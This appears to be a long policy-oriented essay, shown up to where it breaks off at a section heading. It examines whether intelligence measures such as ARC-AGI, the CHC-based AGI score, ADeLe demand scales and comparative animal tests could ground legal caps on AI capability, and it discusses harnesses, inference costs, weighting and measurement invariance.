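In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the anytime test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard learning program that keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to bring in each situation.

The test consisted of seven small worlds with three to nine cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards behind them. The player had to work out which figure was which and then follow the rewards. The smallest world allowed 20 moves and the largest 80. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol like a skull for Evil would have given them a hint that the program couldn't use. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0.

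The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 20 pairs of results, the estimate of that difference is imprecise. The paper's test statistic implies a 95% interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, which is still narrow enough to rule out a large human advantage. Both people and Q-learning did worse when the patterns were more complex, so the scores were not just noise.

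A cap set at the human average on this test would have banned Q-learning, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider very intelligent. They therefore attributed the equal scores to a flaw in the test, and concluded that a test might be valid for people, or for machines, and still fail to put both on a common scale. In human testing, this is called a lack of measurement invariance. Q-learning and people probably reached the same score for different reasons. A program that fills in a table is well suited to a tiny world in which it can see everything, and the neutral symbols kept people from using most of the knowledge they normally rely on.

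The experiment was a small pilot, and several features favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to tune Q-learning for this kind of world, and the people had little time to learn. A longer test with more complex worlds might have separated the people's scores from the program's, though some people already found the hardest patterns very difficult, and Q-learning also improves with more moves.

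Members of the project still wanted a common scale. In The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, they proposed a new discipline, universal psychometrics, to measure people, animals and machines with tests derived from computer science. It borrows the use of rewards from animal psychology, since testers can't explain a task to an animal in words. They consider results like the one for Q-learning useful, because such results show that a test can turn out to be wrong and help researchers design a better one. They also acknowledge that a practical universal test is still far off. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) criticize existing tests for lacking either a mathematical foundation or the ability to assess every kind of system. The 2011 test was meant to provide both, but it couldn't distinguish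 Q-learning, which relies on a lookup table, from the people tested at a university department.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. He proposed this because a high score may show only how much training a system has had. Programs have played Go better than any human without being able to do much else. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

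The last condition is hard to meet when comparing people with AI systems. Chollet's tests therefore avoid language and cultural symbols, and rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and collide, or that a shape can have an inside and outside. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

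ARC-AGI-1, the original version, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a made-up example, each input contains several scattered shapes, and each output contains only the symmetrical one. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

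AI systems took five years to solve half of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Training language models on more text made little difference. In 2024 some teams let their programs keep training on each puzzle's examples during the test, and the best reached 53.5%. Language models could also do this kind of puzzle once OpenAI developed its reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch's formula implies that the strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all of the puzzles.

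ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in the same format that require longer chains of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The winning entry in that year's competition solved 24%, but the large companies' reasoning models made rapid progress. The foundation believes that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. This works even if the test's private puzzles never leak. As evidence, the foundation cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code.

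If the foundation is right, companies gave their models skill at ARC-AGI through enormous practice, and the resulting scores looked like evidence of efficient learning. The test was supposed to prevent this.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the human baseline

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games helps little. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped the new scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn.

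To set the human standard, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The foundation says that humans solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people solve each one, but an average person would not get 100%. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

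The score for a completed level is

level score = (baseline actions / actions used)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and no bonus can lift the score for a game above 100%.

Because of the square, the total is hard to interpret. A cap would treat two models that score 62.7% the same, even if one completes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline and the other matches people in 63 games out of 100 but learns nothing in the remaining 37.

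At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, whose results the foundation published on 3 September 2026, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved. A cap halfway up the scale would give little warning, because a model can go from failing a game to mastering it in one release.

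The early scores also raise doubts about validity, because models with low scores can still have advanced skills. Opus 4.6 got 0.5% despite its time horizon of about 12 hours in software. Sol would have been legal under a cap at 10%, though OpenAI labels it a "cybersecurity expert" on its own graph. This fits Chollet's view, in which a model can be very skilled in fields it has trained on and still learn unfamiliar games badly. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to measure skill as well. A high score could also overstate a model's intelligence. ARC Prize says that Astra's result doesn't prove that it has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

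### The model and the system around it

Astra's two scores come from the same model with different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested both at every level of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000):

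| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score, with the same harness as Sol, is 62.7%.

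With a cap at 80%, Astra would be legal on one harness and illegal on the other. The Standard harness has the advantage of treating all companies alike, and ARC Prize also thinks a truly general system should be able to manage with it. But the adapter contains nothing specific to the games. It reflects how OpenAI designed the model to work, and removing it may hide some of the model's ability. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) makes a similar point about Stephen Hawking, who would have done badly on a conventional intelligence test because he could hardly speak or move. Testing him without his speech equipment would not have measured his intelligence.

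Other harnesses provide real help. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tried them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of a game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the boundary between model and harness moves over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

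A cap should probably apply to the model but use the highest score testers can get from it with any general-purpose harness, including the developer's own. The harm lawmakers fear would come from the whole system, and a company that passed with a bare model could add a harness the next day. Banning particular harnesses would be much harder, because customers can write their own. Under this rule, though, a model's score can rise after approval without any change to the model. A regulator would have to repeat the test whenever someone found a better harness, and might have to withdraw a product that millions of people already used.

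### Inference spending

Inference is the computation a model performs when it is used, and a score can depend heavily on how much of it the testers allow. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. But it did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and the maximum-effort run was the cheapest on both harnesses. ARC Prize doesn't explain these results, but the maximum-effort runs may have been cheapest because a model that reasons more needs fewer moves, and each move costs money.

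A regulator therefore can't assume that the most expensive run or the highest setting gives the highest score. Testing every setting once on both harnesses cost about $360,000. That is affordable for a few leading models, but a hundred repetitions would cost $36 million. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. This barely affects the score, since a level completed at that point would earn at most 4%.

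If the law had set a fixed budget of $20,000 per run, all six Standard runs would have ended early, while four of the six Adapter runs would have finished. A fixed budget will also buy more computation as prices fall, so a model could pass this year and fail the same test in two years.

If intelligence is efficiency, the score depends on which resource the testers count. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions data, time, computation and risk, but the test counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for hours between two moves without lowering its score. Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did, yet its high-effort run with the adapter cost about $340 per game, averaged over the 55 games. The human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it. Astra was therefore more efficient than people in its use of actions but roughly twenty times less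 efficient in its use of money.

### Generality in place of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) want to stop measuring intelligence. They argue that intelligence tests for AI combine three assumptions: that a good system should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent them, and that an underlying property called intelligence explains success. They think evaluation needs only the first, which they call generality and define as a model's average performance across all the tasks it might face.

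Their evidence is that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on benchmarks of practical tasks. Popularity with voters is a poor measure of dangerous ability, so the LMArena comparison is of little use for deciding on caps. The near-zero ARC-AGI-3 scores of models that were already good at programming support the argument better.

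The proposal has a clear advantage for setting a cap, because nobody would have to prove that a model is intelligent, and a court would only have to accept that it performs above a stated level across many tasks. The proposal is also compatible with the general factor found in benchmark scores, whatever causes that factor.

But the paper calls two different quantities generality, and one of them would be dangerous as a limit. Besides the average, Dhar and colleagues use a formula that measures how tightly a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty, and so how predictable its failures are. If a model solves everything up to difficulty L and nothing beyond, the formula gives √(12/L³). A weak model with L = 2 gets 1.22 and a much stronger one with L = 10 gets 0.11, so a cap on this quantity would ban the weak model and allow the strong one.

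The average avoids this problem but depends on the mix of tasks. It has the same form as Legg and Hutter's formula, except that the weights come from a chosen mix of tasks instead of the reference machine. Suppose model A succeeds at 90% of programming tasks and 30% of biology tasks, and model B at 50% and 80%. If programming makes up four fifths of the test and biology the rest, A averages 78% and B 56%. With the shares reversed, A averages 42% and B 74%. A cap at 70% would ban only A under the first mix and only B under the second.

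Lawmakers choosing a list of tasks would at least understand what they were choosing. They could give more weight to tasks they consider dangerous, defend that choice in public, and have an independent body write new tasks for each test, none of which they could do with a reference machine. The test would measure how well a model does the tasks on the list, and lawmakers would still need a separate reason to believe that the result indicates anything about tasks they had left out.

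## Profiles of abilities compared with human performance

A cap could limit how many different kinds of ability a system combines without restricting systems that excel at only one. Inverted Passion's essay *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI* calls for such a rule because its author fears that a few companies will use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to automate all economically useful work and keep the wealth. Governments would score each new system on the dimensions that psychologists use to describe adult minds, and forbid companies to deploy any system above a threshold. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, would stay legal however good they became, as would research on general systems. The author compares the rule to pollution standards for car engines and suggests that governments revise the measure every quarter.

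The author takes the scoring method from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. A program that only did bookkeeping could put bookkeepers out of work while staying far below any limit on generality. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that some dangerous systems, such as an AI that can engineer a pandemic, could arrive before AGI. So even a perfectly measured cap on generality would leave some of the worst risks to other rules. Whether the cap could limit generality itself depends on whether tests of human abilities work on machines, and on how the results are combined.

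### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

All human mental tests correlate to some degree, which gives rise to the general factor, but some correlate more closely than others. Someone with a large vocabulary probably also knows a lot of history, but may be only average at imagining how a shape looks when it turns. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model describes these patterns with three layers of abilities. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a target, are at the bottom.

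The psychologist Kevin McGrew combined the older theories behind the model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces his list of 16 broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, visual processing, short-term memory, speed, smell and touch. The model summarises over a century of statistical work on human test results, and most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow it, at least implicitly. It therefore has much better support than any list of abilities AI researchers have drawn up, but all of that support comes from testing people.

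### A score in ten parts

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out physical abilities and divide the rest into ten domains worth 10% each, so a system that passes every task scores 100%.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the continent most at risk of desertification | 8% | 9% |
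| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
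| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up claims stated with confidence. One sample question asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign.

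The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no model released in 2026 has an official score. A government that had based a cap on this score would have needed someone outside the project to grade those models.

Graders have a lot of discretion. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than supply a fixed set of questions, and they invite people to test systems with the best material available. This makes it harder for a company to train on the test, because the tester can always write new examples. But they accept that different people may reach different totals, and that readers will have to judge whether a grader was reasonable. When the definition came out, Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) reported 58% for GPT-5, one point more than in the current version. A single judgement can change the total by more than that, since transcribing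 speech alone is worth four points. Before using the score in law, a regulator would have to give several graders the same system and see how much their totals differed.

Most graduates would also score well below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this score represents someone who has mastered everything in the test. A lawyer who has forgotten all her calculus would lose two points. So a cap at 100% would allow systems more capable than an ordinary educated person, although voters might easily think it wouldn't.

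### Equal totals and different weights

Two systems can reach the same total with opposite strengths, as in this invented example:

| Domains | Maximum | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning | 40 | 38 | 12 |
| Working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval | 30 | 8 | 27 |
| Vision, hearing, speed | 30 | 14 | 21 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **60** |

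System A could help a chemist design a molecule but would forget the project by the next day. System B could watch a shop for a month and recall every customer, but couldn't solve an equation. Lawmakers might worry about weapons with System A and surveillance with System B, but any cap on the total score would treat them the same.

The total doesn't isolate generality either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes an earlier framework, by Morris and colleagues, that separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). The AGI score combines the two. A system with full marks in five domains and a system with half marks in all ten both score 50%, although the second covers twice as many domains.

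Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. Recalculating GPT-5's total from their own results shows how much this matters:

| Weighting | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged, nine equal domains | 61% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning count double | 66% |
| The three memory domains count double | 50% |

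A 60% cap would permit GPT-5 under the published weights, but would ban it if the regulator counted two kinds of memory as one ability, as McGrew's list does.

Replacing the sum with another formula creates new problems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another way to combine the ten scores. A simple way to penalise uneven profiles is to multiply the scores and take the tenth root, so that one very weak domain pulls the result down. GPT-5 would then get 0, because it scores zero for memory storage. That may be sensible for deciding whether a system has reached AGI, since a mind that can't form memories is badly impaired. But if a cap used this formula, a company could escape the limit by leaving out one ability.

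The published total is also easy to lower. Removing GPT-5's speech and hearing would reduce its score from 57% to 51% without making it worse at mathematics, and a customer could restore those abilities by connecting a separate speech program. Adding a delay to its answers could remove the three points for speed.

It is hard to decide what counts as part of an AI system when measuring its memory. Developers already compensate for missing long-term memory by giving models very long inputs or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not accept them as a substitute for real memory. That is a fair view of how minds work, but a test used for a cap should include the database for the same reason it should include a harness.

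### The dispute over human tests for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests designed for humans and develop new ones. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot was dead.

Their main reason is that the makers of a psychological test choose and score its questions by studying how a particular group of people answers them. A simple version of the usual model is

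score on a question = α + λ × ability + error

Here α is the score that someone with an ability of zero would get on average, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the score depends on the ability. Test-makers estimate both from human answers. If the values differ for language models, the same score no longer indicates the same ability, and measurement invariance fails. For example, when a person hears 20 digits and repeats them, the score depends heavily on memory. A language model usually has the digits in its input the whole time, so its perfect score may show little more than that it can copy text.

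Sühr and colleagues add that the ability itself may not exist in the same form in a machine. Psychologists derived their concepts from people, who have bodies and grow up among other people. The patterns worth naming in language models' behaviour could be quite different.

Their evidence comes mostly from personality tests. Some researchers have concluded that a model has a human-like personality because its average scores are close to human averages. But a personality test often contains opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverses the score for one of them. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both gets a 4 and a 2, which average 3. Human averages in one large sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can look normal. When researchers examined how answers to different questions vary together, they did not find the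 human pattern.

This evidence is weaker against tests of ability, because a model that solves a calculus problem has shown that it can solve that problem, whatever the problem's loading. Using the result to predict other abilities is harder to justify. An adult who did well in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains could almost certainly do many things that nobody had tested, and a cap on general ability depends on the same being true of AI. GPT-5's profile gives reason to doubt that it is, because it combines full marks in mathematics with no ability to store memories, which in a person would suggest a brain injury.

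The practical reply is that lawmakers and the public understand comparisons with people, which is also the appeal of time horizons. They can picture a system that learns a new job as a graduate would. A limit set relative to people, as OpenAI proposes, also requires a human reference point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, rates the CHC-based definition highly for specifying whom it compares machines with. It criticises the definition for not stating whether a system may wait for prompts or must act on its own.

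Both sides have a point, and a regulator could address most of their concerns. It could use human performance to describe how hard a task is without assuming that a machine solves it the way people do. The tests would still need validation on AI systems.

### Rating the demands of each question

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", takes roughly this approach. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They drew their list of abilities partly from the CHC model and partly from research on animals and AI, and dropped concepts such as processing speed, which they consider uninformative about machines.

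Zhou and colleagues first wrote 18 scales for rating questions. Each scale runs from 0 (the question does not require this ability at all) to 5 and above, with a description and three sample questions for every level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two record how unusual a question is and how long it takes. For example, a well-known psychology problem asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

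The scale for length corrects the confusion of length with difficulty, which also affects time horizons. Ten easy sums take longer than one and offer more chances for error, but they require no more skill at arithmetic. The scale for unusual questions helps to detect memorised answers, because common questions are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o because human raters would have been too expensive. To check its ratings, they had five people rate a sample and discuss their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with these final human ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks do not measure what their makers claim. For example, a civil service exam that is supposed to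 test logical reasoning also requires considerable skill in most of the other abilities.

The next step is to derive a model's ability on each scale:

1. The tester picks a scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences, and sorts the questions by their level on it.
2. At each level, the tester keeps only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Otherwise a model might fail a science question because of the mathematics in it.
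3. The tester calculates the model's success rate at each level and fits an S-shaped curve.
4. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability score of 4.3 in natural sciences, estimated from 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level of difficulty wouldn't change. The score also doesn't depend on other models, so a new release can't move an old model across a cap, as it can on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

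The profiles of the 15 models in the preprint look sensible. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds.

### How well ADeLe predicts success

A profile can explain why a model fails a question. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. To make more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model that estimates the chance of success from a question's 18 demand levels and how easy the answer is to guess.

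They measured accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. Suppose someone picks one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average error in the stated chance of success |
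|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 4 points |

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of the questions. It matched the program that uses demand levels on familiar tasks (0.84) but did worse on new ones (0.79), and its accuracy dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model tested, while the demand-level program needed four seconds on a laptop chip.

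This is better evidence than general scores usually have, because it concerns individual questions that were not used to build the predictor. But accuracy falls as the questions become less familiar, and a cap has to cover uses nobody has tried yet. At 0.75, the predictor ranks a pair of questions wrongly one time in four. The decline on new benchmarks was also largest, by 0.05 to 0.11, for reasoning models, which include all of today's strongest systems.

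ADeLe is least precise at the top of the scale. The best models in the preprint often succeeded even at level 5, so Zhou and colleagues could not observe where their success rate would drop to 50%. Instead, they assumed that every model fails at level 20 and gave that assumption half of the weight when fitting each curve. An ability score of 6 or 7 therefore depends partly on that assumption, and a regulator would need much harder questions before setting a limit there. The most advanced model tested in the preprint was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

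The coverage is also uneven. This version uses only text, has about 300 questions on modelling other minds, and includes few tasks in which a model must act over many steps, as an AI would have to do to carry out a cyberattack. Some of the scales overlap. Zhou and colleagues found that six of them predicted success almost as well as the full set, so setting legal limits on all 18 would not provide that many independent safeguards.

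The difficulty ratings may be hard to trust under a cap, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would rate the questions used to test OpenAI's newer models and their competitors. Microsoft, which develops its own models, also helped to create ADeLe. Replacing GPT-4o with another rater could change the difficulty levels and therefore every ability score. The scales are public, so an independent body could repeat the ratings, preferably with several models and a larger panel of people.

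### A cap written as a profile

A profile lets lawmakers limit the specific abilities that worry them. One version of the rule sets a maximum on every scale and bans a system that exceeds any of them. This would ban even a narrow scientific tool that was far above the limit in one field, and it would also produce false alarms. If a system that was within every limit had a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of 18 tests, and the errors were independent, it would fail at least one of them about 60% of the time.

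A generality cap would instead ban a system that exceeded the limit on a set number of abilities, say 12 of the 18 scales. This rule would allow AlphaFold, as intended in the Inverted Passion essay. But a company could sell two systems that each exceeded the limit on a different nine scales, and a customer could connect them. Requiring a system to match people on every ability, as the 2025 definition does for AGI, would make the weakest cap, because a system missing one ability would be exempt.

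Capability caps may be most useful for safety when they limit a combination of abilities. A law could forbid systems above level 5 in both knowledge of natural sciences and logical reasoning unless the developer had shown that its safeguards against misuse in biology worked. Lawmakers would need evidence that this combination makes a system dangerous, which ADeLe does not supply. Its scales also do not measure what a system tends to do with its abilities, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to such tendencies.

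Choosing the levels involves two decisions that are easy to confuse. Researchers decide what level 5 means when they write the descriptions and sample questions, and lawmakers decide whether level 5 is too much. The first decision is not purely technical, because every such list of abilities reflects a culture, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement to the *Nature* paper. A legislature could still reasonably leave it to testing specialists, as long as they published sample questions for each level. The second decision is about how much risk to accept, and belongs to elected politicians.

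Companies and researchers would dispute both. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) lists four incompatible ideas of AGI: OpenAI's is based on economic value, Chollet's on learning efficiency, Google DeepMind's on a cognitive profile and Anthropic's on the acceleration of research. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the 2025 definition, rejected the claim. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that he then turned to ten other requirements from a bet, some of which go beyond human-level ability.

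Such shifts do little harm in a public debate, but a legal limit has to stay the same long enough for companies to follow it. With the quarterly revisions that the Inverted Passion essay recommends, a company could start training a legal model that would be banned by the time training ended.

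## Comparisons with animal cognition

People sometimes describe an AI system as having the intelligence of a cat or a mouse. A cap at such a level would be easy to explain, because everyone has some idea of what a cat can do. But it would require a way to rank animals by intelligence and then place machines in the same ranking. Comparative psychologists, who study differences between the minds of species, have worked on ranking animals since Darwin's time. Like AI testers today, they have had to use the same test to compare subjects that differ in almost every other way.

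### Macphail's null hypothesis

In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) argued that no experiment had shown one nonhuman vertebrate species to be more intelligent than another. He therefore proposed the null hypothesis that goldfish, pigeons and chimpanzees are equally intelligent, which psychologists should assume until someone demonstrates a difference. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to an inborn device for learning language.

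A species can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. It may not be hungry enough to work for the food, it may see the signals poorly, or it may have wings when the apparatus is designed for hands. Psychologists call these contextual variables. An experimenter can't make a pigeon and a rat equally hungry, because there is no common scale for their hunger. This is an early example of the problem of measurement invariance, that equal scores may not mean equal ability.

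The remedy is systematic variation, which Macphail took from the psychologist M. E. Bitterman. If a species fails a task, the experimenter repeats the task at many levels of hunger. If the species fails at every level while another succeeds at nearly all of them, hunger probably doesn't explain the failure, and the experimenter tests the next variable. This takes so long that researchers have rarely done it.

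Macphail's main example concerns rats and goldfish. Rats that were used to running for 256 food pellets slowed down sharply when the reward dropped to 16, and became slower than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to four did not slow down at all. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and goldfish don't. But rats also fail to slow down under some conditions, such as when they run for sugar water and the experimenter dilutes it. Bitterman later found, in a different kind of experiment, that goldfish learn to associate two stimuli with each other, the ability he had denied them.

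Macphail thought that much of the history of his field consisted of finding abilities in species that had failed earlier tests. Pigeons, for example, solved a version of a famous chimpanzee problem in which the animal has to stand on a box to reach a banana. Critics replied that the pigeon version differed from the original. Macphail agreed but pointed out that only repeated failure, not differences between the tests, could show that pigeons couldn't do what chimpanzees do.

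This matters for a cap because a company seeking approval has to show that its model lacks some level of ability. A failed test is weak evidence of that unless the testers have also varied the instructions, the tools and the format. But a standard of proof can be too strict. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas called Macphail's condition unfair because journals seldom publish failures. Without published evidence that a species keeps failing, nobody can overturn the null hypothesis.

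Specialists still disagree about whether vertebrate species differ much in intelligence, so lawmakers have no settled ranking of animals to borrow. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species* (2020) agrees with Macphail that no vertebrate species has a kind of ability that others lack, but finds differences of degree, mainly in how much an experimenter must adapt the test before the animal succeeds. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* uses research on birds to argue that intelligence varies between species.

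### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the best-known attempt to give several species one broad set of tests, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They tested chimpanzees, orangutans and German children aged two and a half, who were too young to have been influenced by schooling. The 16 tasks took each participant three to five hours. Ten concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward after someone moves the cup hiding it. Six were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution someone had demonstrated.

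| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | about 68% | 33 to 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | about 59% | 33 to 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether people simply have more general intelligence than apes, in which case two-year-old children should have outperformed chimpanzees on both physical and social tasks. The children did better overall only on the social tasks. Among the physical tasks, they were better at tracking hidden objects, while the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using a stick to reach a reward. Calling these chimpanzees "as intelligent as a two-year-old" would therefore be fair for the physical tasks but not for the social ones.

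The social result could also be explained by the testing conditions. A human experimenter ran all the tests, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the signals of another species. The children had also been speaking for about a year, and a parent sat with them. These apes had grown up in close contact with people, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. In a later experiment, 18 macaques and baboons took the same battery and did about as well as the great apes, which is surprising if the battery ranks species by intelligence.

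Herrmann and colleagues warn that the absolute percentages are not especially meaningful. On some tasks an animal could score 50% or 33% by guessing, and on others it had no chance of guessing right. A score of 68% is 36% of the way from chance to a perfect score on a two-choice task, but 52% of the way on a three-choice task. A cap at "68%, the chimpanzee level" would therefore depend heavily on how many choices the tasks offered.

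### One simple test for 36 species

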